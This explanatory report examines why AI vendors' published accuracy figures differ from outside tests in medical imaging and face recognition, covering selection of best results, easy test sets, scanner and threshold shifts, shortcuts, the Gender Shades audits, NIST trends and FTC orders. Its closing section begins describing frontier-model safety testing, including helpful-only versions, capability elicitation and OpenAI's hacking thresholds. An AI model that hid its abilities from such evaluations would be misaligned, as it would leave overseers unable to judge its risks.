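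Trials between 1971 and 1978 gave the first evidence that ultrasonic testing was less reliable than experts believed. International trials then found that its reliability varied widely between procedures and types of flaw. Meanwhile, inspectors in real plants failed to detect large leaking cracks. In the early 1980s, Pacific Northwest National Laboratory gave inspection teams an improved procedure, better equipment and extra training, but blind tests showed that these changes made little difference.

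These findings persuaded the NRC and the industry that inspectors should have to prove they could find flaws. Industry representatives asked that the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), rather than the NRC, write the requirements, and ASME published them as a mandatory appendix in 1989. The requirements cover equipment, procedures and people. A procedure must detect every flaw in its test, which sometimes includes nearly 100 flaws. An examiner must find enough cracks in a set of cracked and blank samples without making too many false calls.

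If a test has *M* cracks and an examiner must find at least *C* of them, someone who finds each crack with probability *p* passes this part with probability:

P(pass) = Σ (from *k* = *C* to *M*) [*M*! ÷ (*k*! × (*M* − *k*)!)] × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*M* − *k*)

Suppose a test contains ten cracks and an examiner must find at least eight to pass. An examiner who finds 90% of cracks has a 93% chance of passing, compared with 38% for one who finds 70% and 5% for one who finds half. The test removes most poor examiners, but passing it does not prove that an examiner is excellent. To show with 95% confidence that an examiner finds at least 90% of cracks, the test would need 29 cracks, and the examiner would have to find them all. The committee chose a shorter screening test because a larger one would have been too expensive, and relied on separate training requirements to support it.

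The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which the utilities fund for this work, administers the tests. Examiners therefore no longer depend only on their employer's judgement, although the industry still runs the programme.

Examiners who have qualified once may fail later. EPRI's *Nondestructive Evaluation* (2008) gives an average pass rate of 57% in requalification exams for one type of cracking. In a later international trial, the NRC found that performance varied greatly between teams. No technique measured the depth of flaws in welds between different metals accurately enough to meet ASME's requirements. At the North Anna nuclear plant, inspections missed five cracks in a weld of this kind, and workers found them only while preparing the weld for repair.

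## Why claimed and measured figures differ

A vendor can accurately report a real test and still publish a figure that buyers will not see in their own results. The vendor may have picked a version that scored best partly by luck, tested on easy cases or used a different scanner from the buyer's. Several causes often act together when an outside test contradicts an advertised figure, so experiments and calculations that change one thing at a time give a better idea of the effect each cause can have.

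### Picking the best result

If a developer builds 20 versions of a product, each of which truly gets 90% of cases right, and tests every version on 500 cases, the scores will vary by chance, with a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 500), or 1.34 percentage points. The highest of 20 independent scores is on average 1.87 standard errors above the true value, so the top-scoring version should get about 92.5%. Its measured error rate is then a quarter below its true rate, although no version is better than the others. On 500 new cases, the top-scoring version would probably get about 90%.

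With 5,000 cases, the gain from luck shrinks to 0.8 points. It is also smaller if all the versions are tested on the same cases and tend to fail on the same ones. Sensitivity is more vulnerable than overall accuracy because it is calculated only from the positive cases. In a test with 100 cancers, the best of 20 versions with a true sensitivity of 80% would appear to find about 87%. Choosing the threshold that gives the best result on the test set causes the same kind of bias, according to *Statistical Inference for Diagnostic Test Accuracy Studies with Multiple Comparisons* (2021).

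Boulesteix and Strobl (2009), in *Optimal classifier selection and negative bias in error rate estimation*, tried this on data that contained nothing to learn. They took gene measurements from studies of colon and prostate cancer, shuffled the diagnoses at random and tested 124 variants of standard classification methods. The best variant typically had an error rate of only 31% on the colon data and 41% on the prostate data. Random guessing would be wrong half the time. (A method that always chose the more common diagnosis could also beat 50%, so luck may not explain the whole difference.)

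Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks chatbots by asking people to choose between two answers, shows how choosing which results to publish can raise a reported score. For *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), researchers entered two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. The difference was within the margin of error, but a developer who could choose which score to publish could have picked the higher one. The site gave some companies that choice, and Meta privately tested 27 variants before releasing its Llama 4 models.

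A confidence interval does not account for choosing the best of several models if the developer calculates it for that model alone. Karim (2026), in *Does a Developed Comorbidity Index Really Add Value?*, simulated researchers who build several scores for predicting patients' survival, keep the best and compare it with an established score. With one candidate, the usual 95% interval contained the true difference 94% of the time. With 100 candidates, it did so only 70% of the time. Larger samples did not help, because the interval narrowed as fast as the bias shrank. Karim brought the rate back to about 92% by repeating the selection step inside the calculation. The correction matters most when the candidates are about equally good, because chance then has more influence on which one scores best.

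Many published improvements are small enough to be due to chance. *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2025) examined papers from a leading 2023 conference on medical image computing. In those on image classification, the typical improvement in accuracy was one percentage point and the typical test set had 500 images. For 86% of these papers, the researchers estimated a probability above 5% that the new method was not really better than the next-best method. For 58%, the probability was above 30%. Confirming a one-point improvement would take a test set at least eight times as large. The estimates depend on how often two methods get the same images right, which the researchers had to infer from other data. The papers described research methods rather than products on sale.

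Chance variation of this kind can easily make one of two similar products look better than the other, but it is too small to explain a 20-point gap on a few hundred cases.

### Easier cases

The difficulty of the cases can have a much larger effect. For example, software might detect 98% of obvious tumours but only 70% of subtle ones, and correctly clear 98% of healthy people but only 80% of people with scars or other conditions that resemble a tumour. On a test set of obvious tumours and healthy volunteers, its sensitivity and specificity would both be 98%. In a clinic where half the tumours are subtle and half the patients without tumours have such a condition, its sensitivity would be 84% and its specificity 89%.

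Researchers can unintentionally create an easy test set by recruiting sick and healthy people separately, in what is called a case-control design. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* says this compares the "sickest of the sick" with the "healthiest of the healthy". It cites a review by Lijmer and colleagues of 184 diagnostic studies, in which case-control designs overestimated performance threefold. A sensitivity of 80% cannot triple, so the figure must refer to a measure such as the diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds of a positive result in people with the disease divided by the odds in people without it. Tripling that ratio would raise a sensitivity and specificity of 80% to about 87% each.

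Sanayei and colleagues tested one commercial chest X-ray product on several groups of images from the same hospitals. On the 250 most recent X-rays, its sensitivity was 75.2%, compared with the developer's figure of 95.9%. On images the team chose for critical, unusual or solitary findings, it was 50% to 52.5%. These groups contained 20 to 40 images each, but three other models also did badly on them. All four models missed an obvious case of air trapped in the middle of the chest, which can be a surgical emergency.

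Changing the cases lowered the product's sensitivity by more than 20 points at a single site. Independent testers can also mislead readers through their choice of cases, because a test full of hard cases will produce a gap even if the vendor reported ordinary performance correctly. The result on the 250 recent X-rays is the fairer comparison with the developer's figure.

### Changed conditions

A buyer may also use a product with different cameras, scanners or people than the vendor did. *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images* used artificial faces, which could be blurred, darkened or turned by exact amounts, to isolate the effect of image quality. In each of 256 runs, an open-source algorithm searched a gallery of 167 faces for matches to 167 altered images. The gallery contained the right face for about half of those images, and the match threshold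 stayed the same throughout.

Misses increased as image quality fell, especially with blur and low resolution. False positives were generally most common when images were close to their original quality, although low contrast or excessive brightness could also produce many. The researchers' explanation is that damage to an image lowers its similarity to every face, including the wrong ones. The highest false positive rate was about a twentieth of the highest miss rate. As quality fell, differences in miss rates between demographic groups grew, to the disadvantage of women and of Black and Asian people.

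Corsight's results in Essex fit this pattern, since the software found fewer people than in the laboratory and raised fewer false alerts than the laboratory figures predicted. But poor images do not always reduce false alerts, since Grother found high similarity scores between very small, blurred faces of different people. The experiment is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size, because it used a tiny gallery and changed one feature at a time, whereas street images are often dark, blurred and taken at an angle all at once.

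People who check the software's matches also have trouble with low-resolution images. In *Peepers & Pixels* (Merino, Pangelinan and colleagues, 2025), participants compared a sharp portrait with a low-resolution one. When the low-resolution image had only 10 pixels between the pupils, they were right 50.7% of the time, about as often as by guessing, but their average confidence was 77%. A human check may therefore fail on low-resolution images, where a police force most needs it.

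*External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022) compared how 86 algorithms performed on internal and external data. Performance was lower on external data for 70 of them (81%). On a scale from 0 to 1, it fell by at least 0.05 for 42 algorithms, about half of the total, and by at least 0.10 for 21. None of the study characteristics examined was associated with the size of the drop, so a hospital could not have used them to predict how well an algorithm would perform on its own data.

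Another review, *Radiology artificial intelligence*, found an average fall of 6% across 77 studies, with results ranging from a 4% improvement to a 44% loss. Both reviews mainly describe research published before 2022, but newer studies show the same tendency:

- *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a 2025 review, covers six models, all of which did worse on outside data. The largest drops were often in specificity. For example, a fracture detector developed on younger patients had a much lower specificity in older ones.
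- *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* reports that the AUC fell by an average of 0.12 on two outside datasets, whichever model the researchers used.

An earlier study, *Inconsistent Performance of Deep Learning Models on Mammogram Classification*, found much larger losses. The reported AUCs of three published models ranged from 0.88 to 0.95, but on three outside datasets, these models and three others that the researchers had built scored 0.44 to 0.65.

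Performance does not always fall on external data. *Imaging-based machine learning for the diagnosis and prognosis of uveal melanoma* describes three studies of this eye cancer in which models performed about as well externally as internally, or better. In one, the AUC rose from 0.864 on internal data to 0.931 on external data. Yu and colleagues warn that a higher external score may mean that the external data were unrepresentative or had leaked into the training set.

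An experiment at Rhode Island Hospital and Warren Alpert Medical School helps explain why results can move in either direction. The team trained one model on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and another on X-rays from its own hospital, then tested each on both collections. Ridley, in *Accuracy of AI algorithms may drop with independent data*, gives the AUCs:

| Training images | Tested on NIH images | Tested on Rhode Island images |
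|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.900 | 0.924 |
| Rhode Island | 0.855 | 0.960 |

Both models scored higher on the Rhode Island images, so these were probably easier to classify. The Rhode Island model scored 0.105 lower on the NIH images, while the NIH model scored 0.024 higher on the Rhode Island images. On each collection, however, the model trained on local images scored higher, by 0.045 and 0.036. These two differences are a better estimate of how much performance drops when a model comes from elsewhere. Comparing a model's internal and external scores mixes this drop with the difference in difficulty between the collections.

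Tests on external data also miss some weaknesses. AuntMinnie's *New study questions reliability of bone age AI* reports that University of Maryland researchers tested a bone age algorithm that worked well on external hand X-rays. When they applied simple changes like those that occur in clinics, its estimates became inconsistent, and some errors were large enough to matter for patients.

### Shortcuts

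A model can give right answers for the wrong reason. For instance, a developer might combine X-rays of 1,000 hospital patients, 300 of whom have pneumonia, with X-rays of 1,000 clinic patients, 10 of whom do. A model could learn to recognise the hospital from its scanner settings or from a marker in the corner of the image. If it then flagged every hospital image and no clinic image, it would find 300 of the 310 pneumonia cases, a sensitivity of 97%, and correctly clear 990 of the 1,690 other patients, a specificity of 59%. Its AUC would be about 0.78, but on images from the hospital alone it would do no better than chance, because it had learned nothing about pneumonia.

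Internal validation cannot reveal this fault, because the shortcut works just as well on test images from the same two places. AuntMinnie's *How well does imaging AI perform in the real world?* quotes Oermann, a researcher on a multi-hospital study, as saying that performance fell significantly at three of five test sites. Either shortcuts or ordinary differences in patients and equipment would produce such a drop.

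A more direct check is to remove the suspected clue. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, so a model might learn to detect the tube instead of the collapse. It would then tend to miss untreated patients, for whom an alert is most useful. Sanayei and colleagues therefore included 20 X-rays of collapsed lungs with tubes and 20 without. They suggest that a hospital that finds this weakness could switch off the software for inpatients and intensive care, where the error would be most common.

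### Thresholds on new equipment

Even if a product still ranks patients well, its old threshold may no longer suit the scores it produces. Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, tested iCAD's ProFound AI on 22,673 mammograms from a Swiss screening programme with three makes of scanner. They first applied one threshold to all the images and then chose a separate one for each scanner:

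| Scanner | Shared threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Own threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens | 23 | 90.5% | 76.9% | 37 | 87.8% | 87.6% |
| GE | 23 | 90.5% | 77.6% | 30 | 90.5% | 83.1% |
| Philips | 23 | 65.7% | 95.4% | 16 | 77.1% | 92.0% |

The software scored Philips images about ten points lower than the others, even after the team adjusted for age, breast density and other differences between the women. The shared threshold was therefore much stricter for Philips images. It flagged 5.0% of them, compared with 23.5% of Siemens images.

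Separate thresholds reduced the share of all mammograms flagged from 18.6% to 12.7% and slightly increased the number of cancers found. But the software missed 8 of the 35 cancers on the Philips scanner. An iCAD executive told the researchers that the training images came mostly from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines, which might explain these misses. The team chose the new thresholds using the same mammograms it used to evaluate them, so the improvement may be partly luck.

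Google's mammography software shows the effect of an outdated threshold more clearly. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues set its threshold with data from 2016 and ran the software in the background at two London screening services in 2023 (*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, 2026). It flagged 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers flagged 3.8% and 5.3%. Its per-breast AUC was 0.98 on both the old and the new data. The software still ranked the images as well as before, so a vendor quoting only the AUC would have reported no change. After the team raised the threshold, the software flagged 6.7% and 10%.

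Routine updates can also change the scores. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes a British programme in which a vendor's preset threshold would have recalled 48.3% of women for further tests. Local calibration reduced this to 13.0%. A software upgrade on the mammography machines then roughly tripled the rate.

When a wrong threshold is the only problem, sensitivity and specificity move in opposite directions. *Efficacy of a comprehensive binary classification model* tested software for images from a swallowed camera. On outside images, at the same threshold, sensitivity fell from 97.2% to 89.7% and specificity from 98.7% to 76.0%, so no new threshold could have restored both. The same is true of the chest X-ray product that Sanayei and colleagues tested.

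### What counts as a correct answer

Testers can also get different results from the same alerts, depending on which cancers they count. Google's software examined mammograms from 115,973 women, of whom 2,001 had cancer according to 39 months of records. Radiologists had found 876 of these cancers at the original screening, another 336 appeared before the next screening, and 789 were found at that next screening. The software flagged 91.3% of the cancers found at the original screening, but only about a quarter of those in the other two groups.

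| Cancers counted | Sensitivity |
|---|---|
| Found at the original screening | 91.3% |
| Also those found before the next screening | about 73% |
| Also those found at the next screening | 54.1% |

The lowest figure may partly reflect a strict standard, by which the first human reader found only 43.7% of cancers. That standard counts later cancers, some of which may have been invisible or absent when the women had their first mammogram. The highest figure can overstate accuracy because it leaves out every cancer that the original screening missed.

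Radiologists' reports are a convenient reference standard, but they contain errors. If 100 patients have a tumour and the reports mention only 80 of the tumours, software might flag 76 of those 80 and 4 of the other 20. Its sensitivity would be 95% against the reports but 80% against the truth, and the four extra tumours it found would count as false alarms. This method would understate the accuracy of software that is good at finding tumours radiologists overlook, and overstate the accuracy of software that misses the same tumours they do.

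A panel of experts can correct one reader's mistake but cannot mark a tumour that nobody can see. A biopsy is more reliable, but doctors normally take one only when something already looks suspicious, so a test limited to patients with biopsies leaves out the cancers that everyone missed.

### Company involvement

Company funding or staff can affect a study through any of these choices, and also through the decision whether to publish it. The evidence that it raises published scores is weak. *Performance and Clinical Utility of Deep Learning*, a 2026 meta-analysis of software that detects a common eye disease, compared six studies with vendor involvement and eight without:

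| Vendor involved | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 93% | 96% |
| No | 89% | 88% |
| p-value for the difference | 0.21 | 0.07 |

The difference in specificity would matter if it were real, since it means 4 false alarms per 100 healthy people instead of 12. However, the meta-analysis made 22 such comparisons and found two p-values of 0.08 or less, about as many as would be expected by chance. Vendors may also have tested better software than the academics did. The studies do not show whether a company and an independent team would get different results from the same product.

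Companies sometimes publish unflattering findings. Google staff co-wrote the mammography study that disclosed the 54.1% sensitivity and the outdated threshold. Reviewers can count only published studies, so they cannot tell how many companies kept similar results private.

### Claims with no adequate test

Some claims fail because no test supported them, as the US Federal Trade Commission alleged about IntelliVision's claim of "zero gender or racial bias". Corsight's "bias differential" came from NIST results, but only selected ones.

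A developer can also publish a wrong figure by mistake. Christodoulou and colleagues describe data leakage, in which information from the test images reaches the model during training. This can happen if developers adjust the brightness of all their images using the overall average before dividing them into training and test sets. The developers may believe the inflated score, and outsiders who see only that score cannot tell leakage from deliberate exaggeration.

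Nobody knows how common unsupported claims are. Regulators investigate few companies, and they choose cases because something already looks wrong.

### How much each cause explains

The table sorts the main examples by what the testers compared. In this section, "honest developer" means one who runs a real test and reports all its results, including the unfavourable ones.

| Comparison | Example | Would the gap remain if every developer were honest? |
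|---|---|---|
| Best score and true performance | 92.5% and 90% for 20 equal versions | Yes, unless the developer retested the winner on new cases |
| Same alerts, different reference standards | 91.3% and 54.1% sensitivity (Kelly and colleagues) | Yes |
| Same threshold, different scanners | 90.5% and 65.7% sensitivity (Blum and colleagues) | Yes |
| Developer's test and a hospital's patients | 95.9% and 75.2% sensitivity (Sanayei and colleagues) | Probably, at least in part |
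| Laboratory and street | 89.3% and 50.7% of people recognised by Corsight's software | Yes, since both tests were independent |
| Selected and full results | Corsight's "bias differential" | No |
| Claim and test record | IntelliVision's claim of zero bias | No |

The largest measured gaps in the table can arise without dishonesty. Differences in cases, equipment or reference standards can each change sensitivity by 20 points or more, whereas choosing the best of 20 versions on a 500-case test adds only two or three points. Changes of 20 points are striking examples, however, and the average loss on outside data in the radiology reviews was much smaller.

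Honest reporting would still help buyers, because vendors can often foresee a gap between claimed and measured accuracy. A company that trained its software mostly on scans from three makes of scanner could warn hospitals that use other makes. A vendor that advertised a sensitivity of 91.3% could also publish the measured figure of 54.1%.

No outside test in the table repeated a vendor's own test with the same images, software version and settings, so some of the original figures may have been wrong. A changed threshold cannot fully explain the gap in the chest X-ray test, because both sensitivity and specificity fell. The developer's cases may have been easier, its reference standard may have been more lenient, or its model may have relied on shortcuts. Sanayei and colleagues could not separate these explanations because they did not report results on the developer's images. The laboratory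 and street tests of Corsight's software also differed in several ways at once.

Testers could narrow down why the figures differ by running the product on both the vendor's images and the buyer's, with the same version, threshold and reference standard. Doctors would also read both sets without the software. Suppose the product matched the vendor's figure on the vendor's images. If both it and the doctors did worse on the buyer's images, the buyer's cases would probably be harder. If only the software did worse, the likely causes would be unfamiliar equipment or patients, a shortcut the software learned from the vendor's images, or leakage between the vendor's training and test data.

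## Whether outside testing improves products and claims

People who call for audits usually hope that publishing a fault will lead the company to fix it. This is hard to check, because the software might have improved anyway. The closest thing to an experiment involves software that labels faces as male or female.

### The Gender Shades audit and its follow-up

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three gender classifiers in the spring of 2017. The classifiers were online services sold by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii (Face++). The test images were official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three Nordic countries. The researchers grouped the members by sex and by skin shade, using a six-point scale from dermatology.

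Overall, the classifiers were right about 88% to 94% of the time. They mislabelled at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men, but between 20.8% and 34.7% of darker-skinned women. Random guessing would be wrong half the time. Error rates for darker-skinned women were still 24% to 36% in the South African portraits, which had consistent lighting and poses, so poor photographs do not explain the difference. None of the companies' documentation gave accuracy figures on existing gender benchmarks, so the audit did not contradict a specific vendor claim.

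The companies received the results in December 2017, and the researchers published them with the companies' names in February 2018. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 with the same portraits and added Amazon and Kairos, a smaller face recognition company. The table gives error rates for darker-skinned women.

| Company | In the first audit? | 2017 | August 2018 |
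|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Megvii | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |

All three companies in the first audit released new versions within seven months. IBM took 66 days and the other two about 190.

IBM also tested its new version on its own imitation of the audit and reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, about a fifth of what the auditors measured. IBM counted only answers in which the software was more than 99% confident, while the auditors counted every answer. In the 2017 test, IBM's software was least confident about darker-skinned women, so this rule probably left out many of the hardest cases. A customer who needed a label for every face would have got the higher error rate.

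### Amazon's objections

Matt Wood, general manager of artificial intelligence at Amazon's cloud division, called the follow-up "misleading" in AWS's *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*. He argued that Rekognition, Amazon's image analysis service, uses different technology to label a face as male or female than to recognise a person, so errors in the first task can't be used to judge accuracy in the second. Buolamwini replied that any system that analyses faces needs checks for bias, and that police can use gender labels to narrow a search, according to Biometric Update's *Buolamwini responds to Amazon as police admit facial recognition recommendations not followed*. Wood was right that the follow-up could not measure false matches, but it did test a feature that Amazon was selling.

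Wood also objected that the researchers had not stated their confidence threshold, and noted that Amazon recommended 99% for police work. Buolamwini replied that software can be confident and wrong, and that many customers keep the default settings. When Wood pointed out that Amazon had made significant improvements in November 2018, after the test, Buolamwini asked how many customers had adopted the new version.

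Amazon tested the new version on more than 12,000 images, with 1,000 men and 1,000 women from each of six ethnic groups, and found no significant difference in accuracy between ethnicities. A test that large would almost certainly have revealed a gap close to 31 points. But Amazon did not publish the images or the error rates, so outsiders could not tell whether the update had fixed the problem or the test photographs were easier.

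In a separate face recognition test, Amazon compared parliamentary portraits with a million other images and found no false matches at the 99% threshold. That result does not show how often the system missed true matches.

Biometric Update's *Group of researchers calls for Amazon to stop selling biometric Rekognition* reported that 26 other researchers, including a former principal scientist at Amazon's cloud division, disputed Amazon's response to the audit and asked the company to stop selling Rekognition to police.

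The auditors had industry links. Gebru worked at Microsoft Research when the first audit appeared, and WHYY's *Researchers say Amazon face-detection technology shows bias* noted that Raji was a research mentee at Google, which competes with Amazon in cloud computing. These links are a reason for other teams to repeat the tests, though they don't show that the results were wrong.

### Did the audit cause the improvement?

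IBM and Microsoft both referred to Gender Shades when they announced their new versions, which is the most direct evidence that it influenced them. In August 2018, the three companies from the first audit also had lower error rates than the two companies that were new to the audit. However, if the first audit had made no difference and every ranking were equally likely, those three would have the three lowest error rates one time in ten.

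A bigger weakness is that nobody tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017. Their overall error rates in 2018 were 8.7% and 6.6%, within the other three companies' range of 6.3% to 12.1% a year earlier. Companies outside the audit could have made no progress, or they could have improved just as fast from higher error rates. The researchers also did not choose the first companies to audit at random.

The largest improvements were for darker-skinned women, the group the audit had drawn attention to. But any general improvement would probably have helped this group most, because the error rate for lighter-skinned men was already below 1%.

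Kairos knew about the problem but did not fix it quickly. Its chief executive responded publicly to the first audit, yet the company's product still mislabelled more than a fifth of darker-skinned women that August.

It is less clear whether outside testing prompted Amazon to change its product. SBS's *Amazon is pushing facial technology that a study says could be biased* reported that Buolamwini sent the company preliminary results privately, retested its product a couple of months later and found no improvement. That may have been too soon, since Microsoft and Megvii needed about six months. Amazon released an update in November, about five months after the letter and two months before results naming the company were published. The update could have been a response to the letter, preparation for bad publicity or routine development.

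Raji, Gebru and colleagues ran a third test in October 2019, reported in *Saving Face* (2020). They tested Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai on 1,600 photographs of 80 celebrities. No earlier public audit had covered Clarifai. The table shows the difference in accuracy between the best and worst of four groups defined by sex and skin shade.

| Company | Gap in labelling gender | Gap in estimating age |
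|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0.25 points | 29.5 points |
| Amazon | 0.50 points | 29.1 points |
| Clarifai | 19.1 points | 11.2 points |

With 400 photographs per group, the gender gaps for Microsoft and Amazon amount to one or two photographs. Clarifai could also draw on the general progress in neural networks, so its gap suggests that this progress alone did not solve the problem. However, Clarifai may have had a weaker product.

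Microsoft and Amazon had not achieved anything similar for age, which the earlier audits did not test. Raji and her co-authors suggest that audits may give companies an incentive to improve only on the tasks that auditors measure. Clarifai had a smaller age gap but was less accurate, with estimates within eight years of the true age only 55% of the time, compared with 74% for Microsoft. Each group contained only 20 people, so a few who look unusually young or old could change the age gaps considerably.

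The audits probably sped up fixes to gender labelling, but the evidence cannot show by how much. A stronger study would test more companies privately, publish the results for a random half, then retest all of them.

### The long-run fall in NIST's error rates

NIST's face recognition tests cover a longer period and many more companies. *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2018) repeated a 2013 test exactly, with the same gallery of 1.6 million people. The table compares the most accurate algorithms of each year.

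| What counts as a miss | October 2013 | June 2018 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right face is not ranked first | 4.1% | 0.23% | 18-fold |
| The right face is not in the top 20 | 2.9% | 0.15% | 19-fold |
| The right face is below a threshold that holds FPIR to 0.1% | 9.7% | 1.6% | 6-fold |

Progress was much slower on the last measure, which also limits false positives. A vendor that quoted only the first row would exaggerate the improvement for a customer who cannot check every candidate by hand.

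Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2*, put error rates about 100 times below those of 2010. Results from the repeated test support a smaller improvement. NEC, which had the best algorithm in 2013, had cut its misses by about 30% since 2010. Combined with the 18-fold fall that followed, this gives a roughly 25-fold reduction by June 2018, and the best entries later that year were even more accurate.

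The trend after 2018 is harder to measure because NIST changed its test images. The old collection included profile views, pictures of objects and people with the wrong identity label. In a gallery of 12 million, NEC's late-2018 algorithm failed to rank the right face first at a rate of 0.31%. When Grother and colleagues excluded the known cases of such images, the same algorithm's rate fell to 0.13%. By March 2021, NIST had removed such images from its regular results, which lowered the miss rates of every algorithm.

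ID Tech reported in July 2024 that NEC missed 0.15% of searches at an FPIR of 0.1%. For the same reason, this figure cannot simply be added to the table. The article does not give the gallery size or type of photograph. In 2018, the best algorithm missed 1.6% of searches at that FPIR in the repeated test but 10.7% in a newer test with 12 million people, so the apparent improvement could be anywhere from about 11-fold to 71-fold.

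Biometric Update's *NIST facial recognition evaluations showcase accuracy gains, new developers* described continued overall improvement in 2024, although progress on mugshots had slowed by then.

**Testing or better technology?** Grother and colleagues, drawing on information from developers, attribute the gains after 2013 to deep convolutional neural networks, which are trained on large numbers of images to learn which features distinguish faces. The timing fits this explanation. NEC's error rate fell by 30% between 2010 and 2013, or about 11% a year. From then until mid-2018, the lowest error rate for ranking the right face first fell by about 46% a year. NIST ran open tests in both periods, so testing alone cannot explain the faster improvement.

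Testing may still have helped the new methods spread. By mid-2018, at least 28 developers had outperformed the best algorithm of 2013. Developers could see from published rankings how far behind they were, and NIST gave them technical feedback between rounds. Customers could also see which products to avoid, since error rates in some tests ranged from a few tenths of 1% to more than 50%.

NIST says its tests have "fostered improvements", but it is judging its own programme, and there is no similar group of untested companies to compare with. Some face recognition vendors never entered the tests, so their progress is unknown. Neural networks probably produced most of the improvement, and open testing probably helped developers and buyers find out which versions worked.

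### Why faults can survive an audit

A developer can raise a product's benchmark score without improving the product equally for everyone. Labeled Faces in the Wild, once a standard public benchmark for face recognition, was about 83.5% White by one estimate that Buolamwini and Gebru cite. One system scored 97.35% on it. If the comparisons had the same mix of people, a system that was right for 99% of White faces and only 89% of others would get exactly that score. A one-point gain in accuracy for White faces would also raise the overall score about five times as much as a one-point gain for everyone else.

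Keeping the images secret, as NIST does, makes this kind of tuning harder. The Gender Shades researchers had also not released their portraits before the 2018 retest, but their paper described the collection well enough for IBM to imitate it. The companies may therefore have tuned their software to official portraits of politicians in general, rather than to the actual test pictures.

Microsoft and Amazon also did well on the different photographs in the 2019 celebrity test, which is some reassurance. However, both companies had evidently used other pictures of many of these people, because Microsoft's celebrity recognition feature named the right person in 98.7% of the photographs and Amazon's in 87.3%.

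An audit can be out of date by the time it is published. Amazon, for example, updated its service between the follow-up test and the publication of the results. Raji and Buolamwini had at least been able to test a product on sale, because anyone could pay to use it. NIST tests prototypes, and in 2018 it advised buyers to check whether their installed software was older than the versions it had tested. Amazon said in January 2019 that customers could not download Rekognition for testing elsewhere, so it did not suit NIST's method.

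Customers can also ignore warnings about settings. The sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, used Amazon's Rekognition to look for suspects. Amazon advised police to use a 99% confidence threshold, but a spokesperson for the office told Gizmodo, as Biometric Update reported, "We do not set nor do we utilize a confidence threshold." The office later explained that it treated the results only as leads and that officers made the decisions. British police chiefs raised the threshold for national database searches to reduce bias, then reversed the change. A more accurate algorithm would have helped in both cases, but a better recommendation from the vendor did not.

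Private audits put less pressure on companies because competitors and customers do not know about them. Buyers cannot tell which of the seven anonymised products in the Sheffield lung cancer test did best, for example, so they cannot switch to it. Private results can still matter if the recipient has the power to act. Essex Police paused its cameras after the Cambridge study, months before the public learned of the pause. IBM also had results from its new version ready when Gender Shades came out, but it knew the paper was coming. Amazon's failure to improve within two months of a private letter is too little evidence to show that confidential audits do not work.

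### What legal orders have changed

A legal order could change vendors' behaviour where publicity has failed, by penalising unsupported claims. The FTC's order against IntelliVision, final since January 2025, requires the company to back any claim about accuracy or bias with competent testing. There is little evidence so far of its effect.

The FTC says IntelliVision stopped claiming "zero gender or racial bias" in early 2024, months before the agency announced the settlement. The investigation may have prompted the change, but the order came too late to have done so. No independent retest published in 2025 or 2026 appears to show whether the software now treats groups more equally. The order requires IntelliVision to keep records of its tests, but not to publish them.

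The order's effect on other companies is also unknown. It binds only IntelliVision, although competitors may read it as a warning. Some vendors have continued to make broad claims since it was issued, such as Overview.ai's "100% accuracy" and Corsight's statement that its system performs consistently for everyone.

IDEMIA Public Security supported its August 2026 announcement with NIST results, including a "Top Tier" place for fairness in false positives. It then told customers they could be confident that they "comply with the most demanding AI regulations in the world". A public test supports the fairness claim, but the compliance claim goes well beyond what NIST measured, because a good ranking cannot establish that a customer's cameras, threshold and procedures comply with the law.

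These examples show that vendors still overstated accuracy after the order, but they do not show that the order had no effect, because nobody appears to have counted such claims before and after it. Researchers could use archived web pages to count how many vendors state an error rate together with the test, date, threshold and software version, and compare American sellers with those that do little business under the FTC's authority. There also appears to be no published before-and-after evidence that a legal order on accuracy claims made vendors' figures more reliable in medical imaging or factory inspection.

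## Frontier AI models: developer results against outside evaluations

A company that releases a frontier model publishes two kinds of results about it. Benchmark scores show how well the model does at mathematics, programming and other work, and the company often uses them in advertising. Safety findings describe what harm the model could help people do, whether its safeguards hold and how it behaves. Anyone can check many benchmark scores by paying to use the released model, but safety findings are harder to check because they often come from a version the company does not offer to the public.

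### How a developer tests a model before release

Testing begins on checkpoints, which are versions of the model saved during training. To learn how dangerous the model's skills are, the company gives it tasks such as planning biological laboratory work or breaking into a simulated computer network. A model that refuses a harmful task may still be able to do it, so testers often use a "helpful-only" version that answers any request. They also have to give it suitable tools, instructions and computing time. Researchers use the term "elicitation" for this effort to bring out a model's abilities. If elicitation is weak, a low score may be due more to the testers' work than to the model's limits.

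The company compares the results with thresholds it has set in advance. OpenAI's thresholds are in its Preparedness Framework, whose top level for hacking is "Critical". Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI explained that a model can reach this level in either of two ways:

- **The exploit criterion.** Without human help, the model can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world critical systems.
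- **The attack criterion.** Given only a general goal, the model can devise a new strategy for attacking hardened targets and carry it out from start to finish.

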